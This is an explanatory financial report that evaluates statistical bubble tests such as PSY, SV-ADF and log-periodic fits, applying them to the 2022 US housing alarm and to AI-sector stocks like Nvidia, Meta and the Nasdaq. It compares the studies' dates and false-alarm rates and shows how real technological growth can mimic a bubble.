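The argument that the alarm was right is based on timing. Coulter and colleagues said that prices were accelerating unsustainably, and the acceleration ended within about three months. Prices have not kept up with inflation since then. A bubble can deflate through years of slow growth as well as through a crash, particularly in housing, where owners are often reluctant to sell for less than they paid.

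One could also call the alarm early, because the correction may still be under way. The 16 months of falling real prices are consistent with this. But this interpretation needs a time limit, since almost any alarm will look early if its defenders can wait indefinitely for a fall.

Later research by the monitor's own economists suggests that the alarm was late. In *Bubble thought*, Martínez García and Pavlidis replaced rents and incomes with households' forecasts of house prices. If buyers know that a bubble may burst, their average forecast allows for a crash, so prices keep exceeding the forecast for as long as the bubble survives. With a required return of 7% and a one-in-ten chance of a crash each year, prices would exceed the forecast by about 12% of the size of the bubble. They added up these forecast errors over time and tested the total for explosive growth.

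Martínez García and Pavlidis (2026), in *Bubbling Up?*, give the dates for this test and for an ordinary test on prices.

| Series | First episode | Second episode |
|---|---|---|
| House prices | Aug 2016 to Aug 2018 | July 2020 to May 2022 |
| Accumulated forecast errors | Nov 2016 to Oct 2018 | Jan 2021 to Aug 2021 |

On the second measure, speculation had ended seven months before the Dallas Fed published its warning. Martínez García and Pavlidis attribute the later price rises to momentum and to fundamentals such as cheap mortgages and limited supply. This measure has its own weakness, because households' forecasts move much more slowly than prices, so a run of unexpectedly good news about fundamentals would also produce large forecast errors in the same direction. The dates also come from research done several years later.

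The first episode in the table counts against the method. Both tests flagged a bubble for about two years from 2016, which Martínez García and Pavlidis call a "silent bubble", but prices didn't fall afterwards and rose sharply again in 2020. In March 2022, Coulter and colleagues described the pandemic boom as the first abnormal behaviour since the early 2000s. Their quarterly test had not flagged 2016–18, although the later monthly test did.

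Martínez García reported in 2022 that the US ratio of house prices to income was explosive, but two years later he wrote that the US had largely avoided exuberance on that measure. Revised data or a minimum-duration rule could explain the change, and in either case anyone relying on the ratio in 2022 would have had a signal that did not last.

The strongest evidence for a false alarm comes from rents. Landlords were asking 16% more in the second quarter of 2022 than a year earlier, but the official measure of rents was up only 6.2% even in the third quarter, because it changes slowly as leases come up for renewal. Part of the explosive price-to-rent ratio therefore reflected this lag. House prices may have reflected expectations of higher rents, just as share prices can reflect expected profits. The equation also omitted other support for demand. CRE Daily's *Dallas Fed Links Immigration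 to 30% of US Home Price Growth* describes a working paper that attributes 30% of the rise in house prices between 2021 and 2024 to unauthorised immigration, although much of that came after the alarm.

The alarm correctly signaled that the pace of growth could not last, but the evidence for a large bubble component is weak. Mortgage rates roughly doubled, which should have lowered fundamental value considerably, yet prices held up. A family that put off buying in March 2022 could not have bought a typical house for much less later, and would have faced a far more expensive mortgage.

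### Do these alarms foretell banking crises?

Central banks monitor house prices mainly because a crash can bring down lenders. A useful alarm for them tends to sound before banking crises and seldom at other times. The Dallas Fed's monitor follows 26 countries, with data back to 1975. In *How to Spot Housing Bubbles*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Martínez García (2024) claims that such methods can detect bubbles in real time without a model of fundamental value. He compares them to blood pressure as an early sign of illness, but gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate.

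Martínez García's account allows a rough check on the two most recent waves. Explosive price-to-income ratios were widespread before the severe crisis of 2008. In the pandemic wave, 14 of 25 countries had explosive real house prices in the third quarter of 2021, but by his account banks and the financial system remained stable. As a predictor of banking crises, the price test would have produced 14 false alarms in that quarter. The price-to-income test would have produced only four, in Portugal, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Germany.

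Martínez García reads the second wave differently. He credits stricter lending standards and other financial regulation with limiting credit and deflating the boom early. On this reading, policy prevented a crisis, and the alarms may have been justified. This is plausible, but it makes the alarms difficult to evaluate, because either a crisis or its prevention would count in their favour. Distinguishing a prevented crisis from a false alarm would require comparing countries that had similar alarms but different lending rules.

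Adding more countries helps less than it seems to, because housing booms increasingly happen in many countries at once. The 14 alarms of 2021 shared causes in the pandemic and low interest rates, much as the earlier wave ended in one global crisis. The record since 2000 is therefore closer to two trials than to 50. A banking crisis followed the first wave of alarms but not the second. Credit is a plausible reason for the difference. Martínez García also identifies rapid credit growth as a major driver of housing booms, and US mortgage payments took 6% to 7% of disposable income at the height of the earlier boom, but only 3.9% in the second quarter of 2022.

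## What have the tests found in AI stocks?

Tests on individual AI stocks have usually found explosive prices, but researchers disagree about which stocks had them and whether the Nasdaq as a whole did. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they set up the tests.

### The studies

Most of the studies cover the "Magnificent Seven", the technology companies Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. According to Fortune (2025), these seven produced roughly 75% of the S&P 500's gains between October 2022 and November 2025.

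The main evidence for a bubble comes from Basele, Phillips and Shi, two of whom helped invent PSY. In *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom* (2025), they found that all seven stocks had been explosive at some point since January 2017. In the AI period, from December 2022 to January 2025, they found speculation in the Nasdaq and in every stock except Apple. In their follow-up, *From Innovation to Speculation* (2026), they again report clear signs of a bubble in most of the seven, concentrated in a few stocks such as Nvidia.

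Maghyereh and Awartani (2025), in *The speculative tech bubbles of US artificial intelligence sector*, ran PSY on 12 companies they considered leaders in AI. Grobys (2025), in *Magnificent 7*, and Stella (2026), in *ECHO*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Bologna, fitted the log-periodic model and named dates. The table also includes results from the BIS, Sarkar and Wells, and Chen and colleagues. The test shown for Chen and colleagues is ordinary PSY, with no adjustment for technology.

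| Study | Data | Period | Method | Finding for the AI boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basele and colleagues | Nasdaq; seven stocks, adjusted for market and industry | Jan 2017 to Jan 2025 | PSY | Explosive: Nasdaq and six of seven stocks |
| BIS | S&P 500 and gold | About 50 years to late 2025 | BSADF | Both explosive at once, for the first time |
| Sarkar and Wells | Nasdaq and 12 stocks, daily | Nasdaq from 2020, most stocks from 2022, to 2026 | SV-ADF, 10% level | None in the Nasdaq; six of 12 stocks |
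| Chen and colleagues | Nasdaq, monthly; seven stocks | Nasdaq from 1975 to 2025 | PSY | None in the Nasdaq; four of seven stocks |
| Maghyereh and Awartani | S&P 500 and 12 stocks, daily | Jan 2014 to Jan 2025 | PSY, 5% level | None in the S&P 500; Nvidia and Meta |
| Grobys | Seven stocks, daily | May 2016 to Jan 2025 | LPPLS | Four stocks, with critical times from February to June 2025 |
| Stella | Nasdaq and seven stocks, closing prices | Late 2022 to mid-2026 | LPPLS | Nasdaq only, with a critical time between September 2026 and January 2027 |

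The two results for the S&P 500 are compatible. Maghyereh and Awartani's data end in January 2025, and the index rose another 13% before the BIS published its finding in December.

### Why the Nasdaq results conflict

Basele et al. and Chen et al. both applied PSY to the Nasdaq and got opposite results, possibly because their data records differed in length.

The Nasdaq fell by 33% in 2022, just before the AI rally. Chen and colleagues use a record of about 51 years, which makes the minimum window 50 months. A 50-month window ending in January 2025 starts in December 2020, and one ending in November 2025 starts in October 2021, so both include the whole fall. A crash inside the window sharply lowers the estimate of φ, and a window that starts in December 2022 won't reach 50 months until January 2027. Until then, a monthly test on this record can't examine the AI rally by itself, so failure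 to detect a bubble is weak evidence against one. The dot-com boom was easier to detect because prices had been rising for most of a decade with only brief setbacks.

A shorter record allows shorter windows. Basele and colleagues' study period begins in 2017, while *Please explain* (2025), an article for general readers about the research, says the data begin in 2010. For monthly data, the usual rule would set the minimum window at 19 months if the data begin in 2017 and 26 months if they begin in 2010. For daily data, it would be only a few months. With windows that short, an analyst can test the rally without including the fall of 2022.

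December 2022 is better understood as the start of the period they examined than as the month when a test detected a bubble. The Nasdaq was at its low late that month, so no explosive rise could yet have been visible.

The start dates also complicate Sarkar and Wells's contrast between a calm Nasdaq and explosive stocks. Their SV-ADF test keeps the first observation in every regression. The Nasdaq sample starts in 2020, so every later regression still includes the boom and fall of 2020–2022, while most of the stock samples start in 2022 and leave out the earlier boom. The index might look different if they also tested it from 2022.

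A test on a broad index can also miss explosive prices in a few stocks, because a stock that makes up 5% of the index adds only 5% to it when its price doubles. A broad index is therefore the right choice when testing for a market-wide bubble, but it is poorly suited to detecting one in memory chips.

### Taking out the market and the industry

A stock can rise quickly because the whole market is rising. Basele and colleagues therefore adjusted the individual stocks before testing them, in two ways that Stella describes. They divided each share price by a market index and tested the ratio. They also estimated how much of each share's movement three common factors could explain:

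Δpₜ = b₁ × marketₜ + b₂ × sizeₜ + b₃ × valueₜ + vₜ

Here Δpₜ is the change in the logarithm of the share price. The market factor is the return on shares in general, the size factor is the return on small companies minus that on large ones, and the value factor is the return on shares that are cheap relative to their accounting value minus that on expensive ones. Adding up the changes explained by these factors gives the part of the price due to them, and the test uses the remainder.

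This adjustment can separate a company's own rise from a general one, but not mania from genuine acceleration. If a company's profits are growing faster than everyone else's, the part of its price left after the adjustment may be explosive even without a bubble. The adjustment can also remove part of a bubble. Grobys calculates that the seven companies made up 34% of the value of the S&P 500 in January 2025, so "the market" already contained much of the AI boom.

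Maghyereh and Awartani instead tested the S&P 500 separately and compared the dates of any bubbles with those in AI stocks. They found only one episode in the index, lasting 20 trading days in early 2018, and concluded that the bubbles in AI stocks had mostly arisen independently of the market.

### Episodes that last for days

Maghyereh and Awartani's overall results look strong. Their tests detected bubbles in eight of 12 companies at the 5% significance level, with a GSADF statistic of 9.06 for Nvidia against a 1% critical value of 3.17. At the 10% level, they also detected bubbles in Microsoft, Broadcom and Cisco, leaving Salesforce as the only company without one.

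But GSADF asks whether a stock was explosive at any time since 2014, and most of the episodes came before the AI boom. Only Nvidia and Meta had any after 2022:

| Company | Episode | Trading days |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 13 to 23 June 2023 | 8 |
| Nvidia | 12 July to 2 August 2023 | 15 |
| Nvidia | 21 August to 7 September 2023 | 13 |
| Nvidia | 8 January to 29 August 2024 | 168 |
| Meta | 2 February to 28 March 2024 | 39 |
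| Meta | 2 to 15 April 2024 | 9 |

Maghyereh and Awartani's dates show that every bubble in the two stocks had ended by August 2024, five months before their data ends, although they write of "ongoing" bubbles. These dates contradict Basele and colleagues, who found speculation in six stocks up to January 2025.

The length of the window is again a likely reason. Maghyereh and Awartani used daily data and a minimum window of 95 days (about four and a half months), although the rule they cite gives 125 days for their 2,870 observations. A test with windows this short can respond to a single jump. The Meta alarm began on the day the shares rose 20%, after the company reported strong results and announced its first dividend. A monthly test with a 50-month window would hardly have responded to that jump.

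The paper also doesn't make clear what data it tested. It describes the data as the logarithm of each company's dividend–price ratio, but Tesla, Amazon, Netflix and ServiceNow have never paid a dividend, so their ratio is zero and has no logarithm. The statistics for those companies must come from some other series, perhaps the price alone, which makes them hard to compare with results from studies that adjusted for dividends or for the market.

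### Volatility, thresholds and dollar prices

Sarkar and Wells found explosive behaviour since 2022 in Alphabet, Nvidia, the chipmakers TSMC, Broadcom and Micron, and the software company Palantir. They date the latest episode in TSMC from September 2025 and those in Alphabet and Micron from October 2025. All three were still under way when the data ended in 2026. They found no sustained episode in Microsoft, Apple or Amazon.

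PWY gave very different results on the same data, flagging 11 of the 12 stocks. In the 2018–2020 data, PWY flagged ten of the 11 companies that had enough history, while SV-ADF flagged only Tesla. Sarkar and Wells attribute the extra detections to PWY's treatment of volatility. That may explain some of them, but so may the much lower threshold in their PWY rule.

Sarkar and Wells also describe their data as adjusted prices and don't mention taking logarithms. If they tested prices in dollars, SV-ADF could flag ordinary compound growth. For a price that grows smoothly, φ̂ − 1 is the daily growth rate, and multiplying it by the number of days gives roughly the total log growth. A price that doubles over 1,000 days gives a value of about ln 2, or 0.69, which is also the threshold for declaring a bubble.

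Real prices are noisy, so the match would only be approximate, but it fits the pattern of the results. By Sarkar and Wells's figures, the Nasdaq roughly doubled between 2020 and 2025. Nvidia rose about eightfold from January 2023 to November 2024, and Broadcom about sevenfold from November 2022 to October 2025. When run on dollar prices, the test might detect little more than large rises in some shares.

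### Two sets of dates for Nvidia

Sarkar and Wells date Nvidia's bubble from January to August 2024 in one place and from November 2023 to September 2024 in another. Maghyereh and Awartani's dates, 8 January to 29 August 2024, match the shorter range almost exactly.

The difference matters because Sarkar and Wells use the timing to support their method. They note that the longer episode began after Nvidia's surprisingly good results in November 2023 and ended after its results in August 2024. If the bubble began in January, the link to the November results is much weaker. Genuine acceleration would also make the price rise sharply when profits beat expectations, so the link is poor evidence of speculation whichever start date is right.

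### How many alarms would chance produce?

If none of the 12 stocks Sarkar and Wells tested had a bubble, testing at the 10% level would still produce 1.2 false alarms on average. If the stocks moved independently, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%.

They found six, which would happen by chance only about once in 1,800 trials under the same assumptions. So false alarms at the stated rate can't explain most of the results, though a reader can't tell which one or two of the six might be false.

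The true false-alarm rate is probably higher than the stated 10%, however. The SV-ADF threshold is more lenient than a true 10% critical value in samples of 1,000 days. Sarkar and Wells also focused on the years after 2020 because the price charts showed the most plausible bubbles there, and they used a different period for Tesla than for most of the others. Choosing periods that look like bubbles raises the false-alarm rate by an unknown amount. If the real rate were 30%, they should expect 3.6 false alarms, and would get six or more 12% of the time.

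The count is even less informative because stocks move together. This doesn't change the average of 1.2 false alarms, but it means they tend to come in groups. TSMC, Micron and Alphabet all began their current episodes within about two months of one another, during the same rally, so they may amount to one piece of evidence rather than three.

The same calculation for seven stocks at the 5% level gives 0.35 expected false alarms, so chance alone is also unlikely to explain the six detections by Basele and colleagues or the four by Chen and colleagues. A shared rise in fundamental value could still explain them.

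### Barely above one

Despite their disagreements, the two studies that measured how explosive AI stocks were reached similar results. Basele and colleagues distinguish "mildly explosive" prices from "local to unity" prices, which have a φ so close to one that they are hard to tell from a random walk. With 1,000 observations, for example, a mildly explosive φ might be 1.03 and a local-to-unity φ 1.001. The researchers found mildly explosive growth only in Nvidia and Tesla, and only between 2017 and 2021. In the AI period, every asset they tested was local to unity.

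Sarkar and Wells calculated 95% confidence intervals for φ from 2022 to 2026. For most companies the interval includes one, so the data are consistent with a random walk. Only Micron's interval lies entirely above one, and Tesla's estimate is below one. Over the whole period, the evidence for explosive growth is therefore much weaker than one would expect from the number of alarms. However, these estimates average calm stretches with any bubbles, so they could hide a short, strong episode.

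### The log-periodic dates

Using data up to 17 January 2025, Grobys fitted the log-periodic model to the seven stocks. He reported significant patterns in Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which made up 65% of the group's value. The fitted critical time was around 14 February for Alphabet and between mid-May and 9 June for the other three. He submitted the paper on 1 February 2025, so these dates were forecasts, but the journal published them only after they had passed.

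The forecast date for Alphabet turned out well. The shares had peaked on 4 February and fell by about 30% by 8 April. For the other three stocks, the market fell too long before the forecast dates. The spring sell-off, which the announcement of new US tariffs made much worse, ended on 8 April, and by early June Microsoft was at a record high. The model allows for a crash before the critical time, but Grobys treats policy shocks as outside the model, so the tariffs make it doubtful that the spring fall counts as a success for the model.

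The fits give little reason to trust the dates. The exponent m was 0.92 for Amazon, 0.98 for Apple and 0.9999 for Microsoft. An exponent of one means steady compound growth, at a little over 20% a year in Microsoft's case. None of the seven fits would pass the filters that Sornette and Johansen used for the Hang Seng, and even Alphabet's curve has waves large enough to imply a negative crash hazard.

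Grobys judged the fits by testing whether the gaps between the curve and the price were stationary. But fitting a flexible curve tends to make the gaps look stationary, so the usual critical values are too lenient. Apple barely passed even by those values, with a test statistic of −3.44 against a critical value of −3.43.

Grobys also refitted the model 20 times, dropping 20 more days from the start of the data each time, and took the stable critical times as a sign of reliability. For Amazon, however, 18 of the 20 refits put the critical time exactly 121 trading days after the end of the data. This suggests that the search had reached the limit of its permitted range, in which case the stability comes from that limit rather than from the market.

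Stella applied stricter filters to more recent data and found the opposite pattern. None of the seven stocks passed, and for six of them m reached its upper limit of 0.9. Only the Nasdaq passed. Stella then repeated the fit on 81 windows of different lengths. The 12 longest passed, with critical times between September 2026 and January 2027 and a median in mid-October.

This forecast has done well so far, but it is a single success for the model, and the odds were fairly favourable. Stella defended the thesis in July, the S&P 500 peaked on 6 October, and by 20 November the index had fallen more than 10%. Falls of that size have begun roughly once every year and a half to two years since 2010, so a five-month period picked at random would have included the start of one about a quarter of the time. Stella also put little weight on the date, since 69 of the 81 windows showed no valid pattern.

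### What prices did after the alarms

The table compares prices at the time of each right-tailed alarm with later prices, from March 2026 for companies and 4 December 2026 for the indices. Company values are approximate.

| Alarm | Value then | Later value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, January 2024 | $1.3 trillion | $4.49 trillion | +250% |
| Meta, February 2024 | $1.2 trillion | $1.65 trillion | +36% |
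| Nasdaq, January 2025 | 19,627 | 24,187 | +23% |
| TSMC, September 2025 | $1.45 trillion | $1.80 trillion | +24% |
| Alphabet, October 2025 | $3.4 trillion | $3.71 trillion | +9% |
| Micron, October 2025 | $0.25 trillion | $0.45 trillion | +80% |
| S&P 500, December 2025 | 6,847 | 7,297 | +7% |

An investor who sold at the end of January 2025, when Basele and colleagues' sample ends, had the best chance to profit that spring. The Nasdaq fell 22% between the end of January and 8 April, so the investor could have bought back at a much lower price, but only for a few weeks. The index was at a new record by the end of June.

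The gains on TSMC, Alphabet and Micron overstate what someone who sold in response to the alarms would have missed. Under Sarkar and Wells's two-month rule, an analyst could not have announced the October alarms until December, when the shares had already risen further. The company values also predate the sell-off of autumn 2026.

In Nvidia's case, the end of the bubble signal was a misleading guide to the share price. Sarkar and Wells date the "collapse" of its bubble to September 2024, when the company was worth about $3 trillion, but that collapse was in the test statistic, not the share price. By their own figures, the shares rose from about $121 at the end of September to $147 in November. They then fell 37% between early January and early April 2025, and briefly traded about a fifth below their September level. But in October 2025 Nvidia became a $5 trillion company, as The Free Press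 reported.

Nvidia's sales also grew faster than its price. When the January 2024 alarm began, its latest quarterly revenue was $18.1 billion. Wang and Chen report revenue of $81.6 billion in the quarter to April 2026, including $75.2 billion from data centres. Revenue had grown to 4.5 times its earlier level, and the company's value to about 3.5 times. Investors who paid the "explosive" price of early 2024 therefore did get sales growth, although much of it came from data-centre building that may not last.

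The BIS warning is the easiest to judge fairly because it has a publication date and covers a broad index. The BIS observed that high values of the statistic had typically preceded negative or subdued returns, and a 7% gain in a year, before dividends, is subdued at most.

Declaring the boom over has been as risky as declaring a bubble. In March 2026 John Higgins, chief markets economist at the consultancy Capital Economics, concluded that the AI stock bubble had burst (Fortune, 2026). The seven companies were then worth about $20.5 trillion, 5% less than in mid-November. The S&P 500 went on to set a record in October.

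The autumn sell-off may still prove some of the alarms right. The S&P 500 would have to fall about 6% from its close on 4 December 2026 to return to its level when the BIS raised its alarm, and the Nasdaq would have to fall about 19% from its close that day to return to its January 2025 level.

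## Why can real technological growth set off the same alarm?

If a test's model of a bubble-free market leaves out a real cause of accelerating prices, an analyst will mistake the acceleration for speculation. A later crash won't reveal the mistake, because bad news about profits can also end a boom that isn't speculative.

### Two explanations for the same prices

Gürkaynak (2008), in *Econometric Tests of Asset Price Bubbles*, surveyed the tests then available and concluded that they could not detect bubbles with satisfactory certainty. Whenever one study found a bubble, another fitted the same data equally well without one by changing the assumptions about fundamentals. Economists call this observational equivalence, meaning that two theories predict the same observations, so we can't use those observations to tell which theory is right.

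The working-paper version, Gürkaynak (2005), notes that the usual bubble-free model assumes investors all have the same information, don't mind risk, discount the future at a constant rate and don't expect the process that generates dividends to change. A new technology most obviously violates the last assumption.

Real technological growth can trigger Kenneth West's 1987 test for bubbles. West estimated the discount rate from successive prices and dividends, and used past dividends to estimate how dividends evolve. Together, these estimates imply how strongly the share price should respond to the dividend, and a different actual response suggests a bubble. But if investors expect a new technology to raise dividend growth, past dividends are a poor guide to their expectations, and the actual response can differ from the implied one without a bubble.

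In 1992, John Cochrane looked for a path of discount rates that could explain the ups and downs of the price-dividend ratio without a bubble, and found a reasonable one. Gürkaynak concluded that the best tests can show that the data are inconsistent with a bubble, but no test can rule out every other explanation.

The survey came out before the PWY and PSY articles, but its criticism applies to them too, because their model of a bubble-free market is a random walk. BIS economists similarly warned, alongside their alarm of December 2025, that it is hard to separate irrational price movements from rational responses to fundamentals that may be unobserved.

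### Cash flows that have not arrived yet

Chen and colleagues turn this general objection into a specific one about technology. They start with dividend growth in year t:

Δdₜ = c + δₜ + εₜ

Here c is normal growth, εₜ is a random shock and δₜ is the extra growth from a new technology. The extra growth rises from zero as companies adopt the technology, peaks and falls back to zero when the technology is mature. Dividend growth is then back to normal, but the level of dividends is permanently higher.

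Investors who foresee this pay for it in advance. The logarithm of fundamental value is today's log dividend, plus a constant, plus the discounted value of the extra growth still to come:

Tₜ = δₜ₊₁ + ρδₜ₊₂ + ρ²δₜ₊₃ + …

The same sum one year earlier began with δₜ, and its remaining terms were ρ times today's sum. Therefore Tₜ₋₁ = δₜ + ρTₜ, which rearranges to

Tₜ = (Tₜ₋₁ − δₜ)/ρ

Before the extra growth begins, δₜ is zero and Tₜ = Tₜ₋₁/ρ, so Tₜ grows at the same rate as a rational bubble does on average. The value of the future growth rises each year only because that growth is a year closer.

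Suppose investors learn in year 0 that dividends will grow normally for five years and then faster for another five, by an extra 4%, 8%, 12%, 8% and 4%. The table uses ρ = 0.97 and gives values in log points, or hundredths of a logarithm, which are close to percentages when small. The price effect is the extra dividend growth so far plus Tₜ. The last column shows a rational bubble of the same initial size that grows at its average rate.

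| Year | Extra dividend growth | Tₜ | Price effect | Rational bubble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 29.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 31.9 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| 5 | 0 | 33.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| 6 | 4 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 34.9 |
| 7 | 8 | 23.5 | 35.5 | 36.0 |
| 8 | 12 | 11.9 | 35.9 | 37.1 |
| 9 | 8 | 4.0 | 36.0 | 38.3 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 39.5 |

For the first five years, the technology and the bubble produce identical prices and dividends, so no test that uses only these two series could tell them apart. In the technology case, the price-dividend ratio, which follows Tₜ, then falls back to its old level as if a bubble had burst. But the price never falls, because dividends catch up with it.

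In the example, most of the price rise comes at once, when investors hear the news, and the price then climbs only about seven log points over ten years. A perfectly foreseen technology therefore doesn't produce a rise nearly as long and steep as that of AI shares.

Tₜ must grow faster when the technology might fail. If there is a one-in-ten chance each year that the technology will turn out to be worthless, Tₜ must grow by about 15% in each year that it doesn't, just as a bubble must if it has the same chance of bursting. The technology and the bubble can both produce accelerating prices followed by a crash. They differ in whether the cash flows eventually arrive, which an analyst can't observe during the boom.

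### How often would PSY be wrong?

Chen and colleagues simulated markets that contained a technology but no bubble. Each history had 300 periods, with normal dividend growth of 2%, a required return of 6% and ρ = 0.95. The technology's effect began in period 80, peaked 30 periods later and ended in period 200. They ran PSY on 200 histories for each setting and counted how often it detected a bubble at the 5% level.

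They tested both the price-dividend ratio and detrended log prices (log prices minus a straight-line trend). In their main setting, where extra growth peaks at 15% a period, PSY falsely detected a bubble in 93% of histories with detrended prices and in 100% with the price-dividend ratio. The table also includes smaller technologies and shows how much each one eventually raises dividends, calculated from the settings.

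| Peak extra growth per period | Final dividends, as a multiple of the level without the technology | False alarms, detrended prices | False alarms, price-dividend ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 3 | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| 4% | 11 | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| 6% | 37 | 20.5% | 29.5% |
| 8% | 122 | 34.0% | 64.0% |
| 10% | 403 | 56.5% | 91.5% |
| 15% | 8,103 | 93.5% | 100% |

The headline result therefore assumes a technology that multiplies dividends by about 8,000. Chen and colleagues justify the 15% peak by citing earnings growth of 30% to 50% at the Magnificent Seven in 2023–2024, and they call their setting conservative. But a few companies' growth over two years is weak evidence about a boom that lasts 120 periods (apparently years, given the growth rates). Chen and colleagues put the extra growth of the late 1990s at about 7%. Judging by the table, the false-alarm rate at that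 level would be roughly 20% to 65%, and this still assumes a 120-period boom.

The exact shape of the hump matters much less than its size. Chen and colleagues tried four shapes with a peak of 8%, and the false-alarm rate for detrended prices stayed between 34% and 40%.

The results also depend on how far ahead investors can see. In the basic model, they know the whole hump 80 periods before it begins. With a 15% peak, the formula for Tₜ implies that the price-dividend ratio quadruples before the first extra dividend arrives. This assumption doesn't fit AI, because real investors did not price in its profits decades before anyone had built the technology.

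This much foresight also takes the logarithmic formula outside the range where it works. A shareholder's return is the rise in price plus the dividend. Dividends can't be negative, so if investors foresee the price path and require a 6% return, they can't expect the price to rise by more than 6% a period. With a 15% peak, however, the formula makes the price rise by about 14% a period at its fastest, which implies a negative dividend yield. This problem arises once the peak exceeds about 5%. At 4%, the largest peak in the table that avoids it, the false-alarm rates are 9.5% and 8.5%.

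The simulations don't run the test on dividends, but analysts can, as Phillips and colleagues did for the Nasdaq. Most of the hump in detrended prices comes from dividends that companies have already paid, so an analyst would probably find dividends explosive too and would not conclude that there was a bubble. This safeguard fails if prices rise before dividends do.

Chen and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate exceeds 5% in large enough samples and approaches 100% for detrended prices. But in the proof the boom gets longer as the sample grows, so the total gain in dividends has no limit. The theorem shows that technology can cause false alarms, but not that a boom of realistic size usually does.

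The paper's own AI results suggest that AI affected the Nasdaq less than the main simulation assumes. If the effect had been that strong, ordinary PSY should almost certainly have raised an alarm between 2020 and 2025, but it did not. The long minimum window, which always included the market's fall in 2022, may partly explain why.

Uncertainty about the size of the technology's effect raises the false-alarm rate further. In another set of simulations, investors had to learn that size from noisy data. With a 4% peak, the false-alarm rate for the price-dividend ratio rose from 10.4% when investors knew the size to 29.0% when they were very unsure of it. For detrended prices with a 6% peak, it rose from 22.8% to 31.2%.

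### What an alarm is worth as evidence

The value of an alarm depends on how much more often it sounds with a bubble than without one. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking that mania and genuine acceleration are equally likely, and the test detects 80% of bubbles. After an alarm, the probability of mania is

0.8 / (0.8 + false-alarm rate)

The table gives this probability for several false-alarm rates. The calculation is illustrative because nobody knows the true power or false-alarm rate for AI shares.

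| Market without a bubble | False-alarm rate | Probability of mania after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk, as the test assumes | 5% | 94% |
| Foreseen technology, 4% peak, detrended prices | 9.5% | 89% |
| Very uncertain technology, 4% peak, price-dividend ratio | 29% | 73% |
| Technology hopes that behave exactly like a bubble | 80% | 50% |
| Foreseen technology, 15% peak, detrended prices | 93% | 46% |

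An alarm is strong evidence of mania if the test's false-alarm rate is 5%, but it slightly favours genuine acceleration if the rate is 93%, because the alarm then sounds more often without a bubble than with one. This reversal is partly an artefact of the calculation, which assumes that the technology is present only when there is no bubble. If the technology is present in both cases, the alarm almost always sounds and leaves the odds close to even.

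A real technology and a real bubble can overlap. Chen and colleagues give an illustrative example in which a very large technology effect begins in period 50 and a bubble begins in period 100. Ordinary PSY raises its alarm in period 59, when there is no bubble yet. An analyst looking back after the crash would probably still praise the test for its early warning.

The 80% row is more worrying than the 93% row because it doesn't depend on an absurdly large technology. It requires only hopes that sometimes collapse and otherwise grow. We don't know how closely hopes for AI follow that pattern, so an alarm could be anything from strong evidence of a bubble to no evidence at all. Chen and colleagues propose subtracting an estimate of the technology's contribution before testing, which helps only if the boom hasn't inflated that estimate.

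### Lower discount rates and uncertain growth

Prices can also accelerate when the return that investors require falls. If dividends are expected to grow at a constant rate g forever, a share's price is next year's dividend divided by R − g, where R is the required return. The table shows what happens if g is 4% and R falls by half a percentage point a year, with each fall coming as a surprise.

| Required return | Price divided by next year's dividend | Change from the previous row |
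|---|---|---|
| 7.0% | 33 | |
| 6.5% | 40 | +20% |
| 6.0% | 50 | +25% |
| 5.5% | 67 | +33% |
| 5.0% | 100 | +50% |

The required return falls in equal steps, but the price rises by a larger percentage each time. A right-tailed test or a log-periodic fit could easily misclassify this as a bubble.

A technology can change discount rates as well as dividends. Chen and colleagues show that if discount rates fall by half a point for every point of extra dividend growth, the technology's effect on the price-dividend ratio is one and a half times as large as it would be if discount rates stayed the same. If discount rates rise point for point with growth, the effect disappears. How serious the false-alarm problem is for AI therefore depends partly on whether faster growth would raise interest rates, and we can't tell that from the share price alone.

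Uncertainty about growth can also justify a high price. Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi made this argument about the Nasdaq in 2006. Suppose investors require a 7% annual return, and a company's dividends will grow at either 2% or 5% a year forever, with equal probability. The share is worth 20 times next year's dividend in the first case and 50 times in the second, or 35 times on average. If investors knew that growth would be 3.5%, the average of the two rates, the share would be worth only about 29 times next year's dividend. The uncertainty adds more than a fifth to the price because fast growth raises the value by more than slow growth lowers it.

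When investors learn the answer, the price rises or falls by 43%. A fall would look like a bursting bubble, even though investors had valued the share correctly given what they knew.

### Can good news bring prices down?

Pástor and Veronesi (2009) go further in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, trying to explain both the boom and the crash without a bubble. According to Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025), the paper won a major finance prize and was the focus of a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2025.

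In their model, a new technology starts out in a few small companies, and nobody knows how productive it will be. Its failure would barely affect the rest of the economy, and investors can spread the risk across many shares, so they don't demand a high return. Good news about the technology raises the profits that investors expect, which lifts share prices. But it also makes it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology, and investors can then no longer avoid the risk by diversifying. They demand a higher return, which lowers share prices.

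The first effect dominates early in a successful revolution, and the second can take over near the moment of adoption. Share prices therefore rise and then fall even though the technology succeeds. Pástor and Veronesi say these "bubbles" can be seen afterwards but not predicted. They report evidence for the model from American railways in 1830–1861 and the internet in 1992–2005.

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, dispute the predicted fall in prices. The original paper has two versions of the model. In the simpler one, the economy decides on a fixed date, eight years into the baseline simulation, whether to adopt the technology. In the more realistic one, it can adopt whenever that is best. Gutierrez and Ready reran the original code and found that prices rise and then fall only in the fixed-date version. In the other version, they rise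 throughout the revolution.

The fixed date changes the effect of news. Just before the deadline, a little good news can move adoption from "never" to "now". The risk to the whole economy jumps, and the resulting rise in the discount rate outweighs the better profits. If adoption can happen at any time, the same news brings the expected date only slightly closer, so the discount rate rises gradually and never outweighs the good news about profits.

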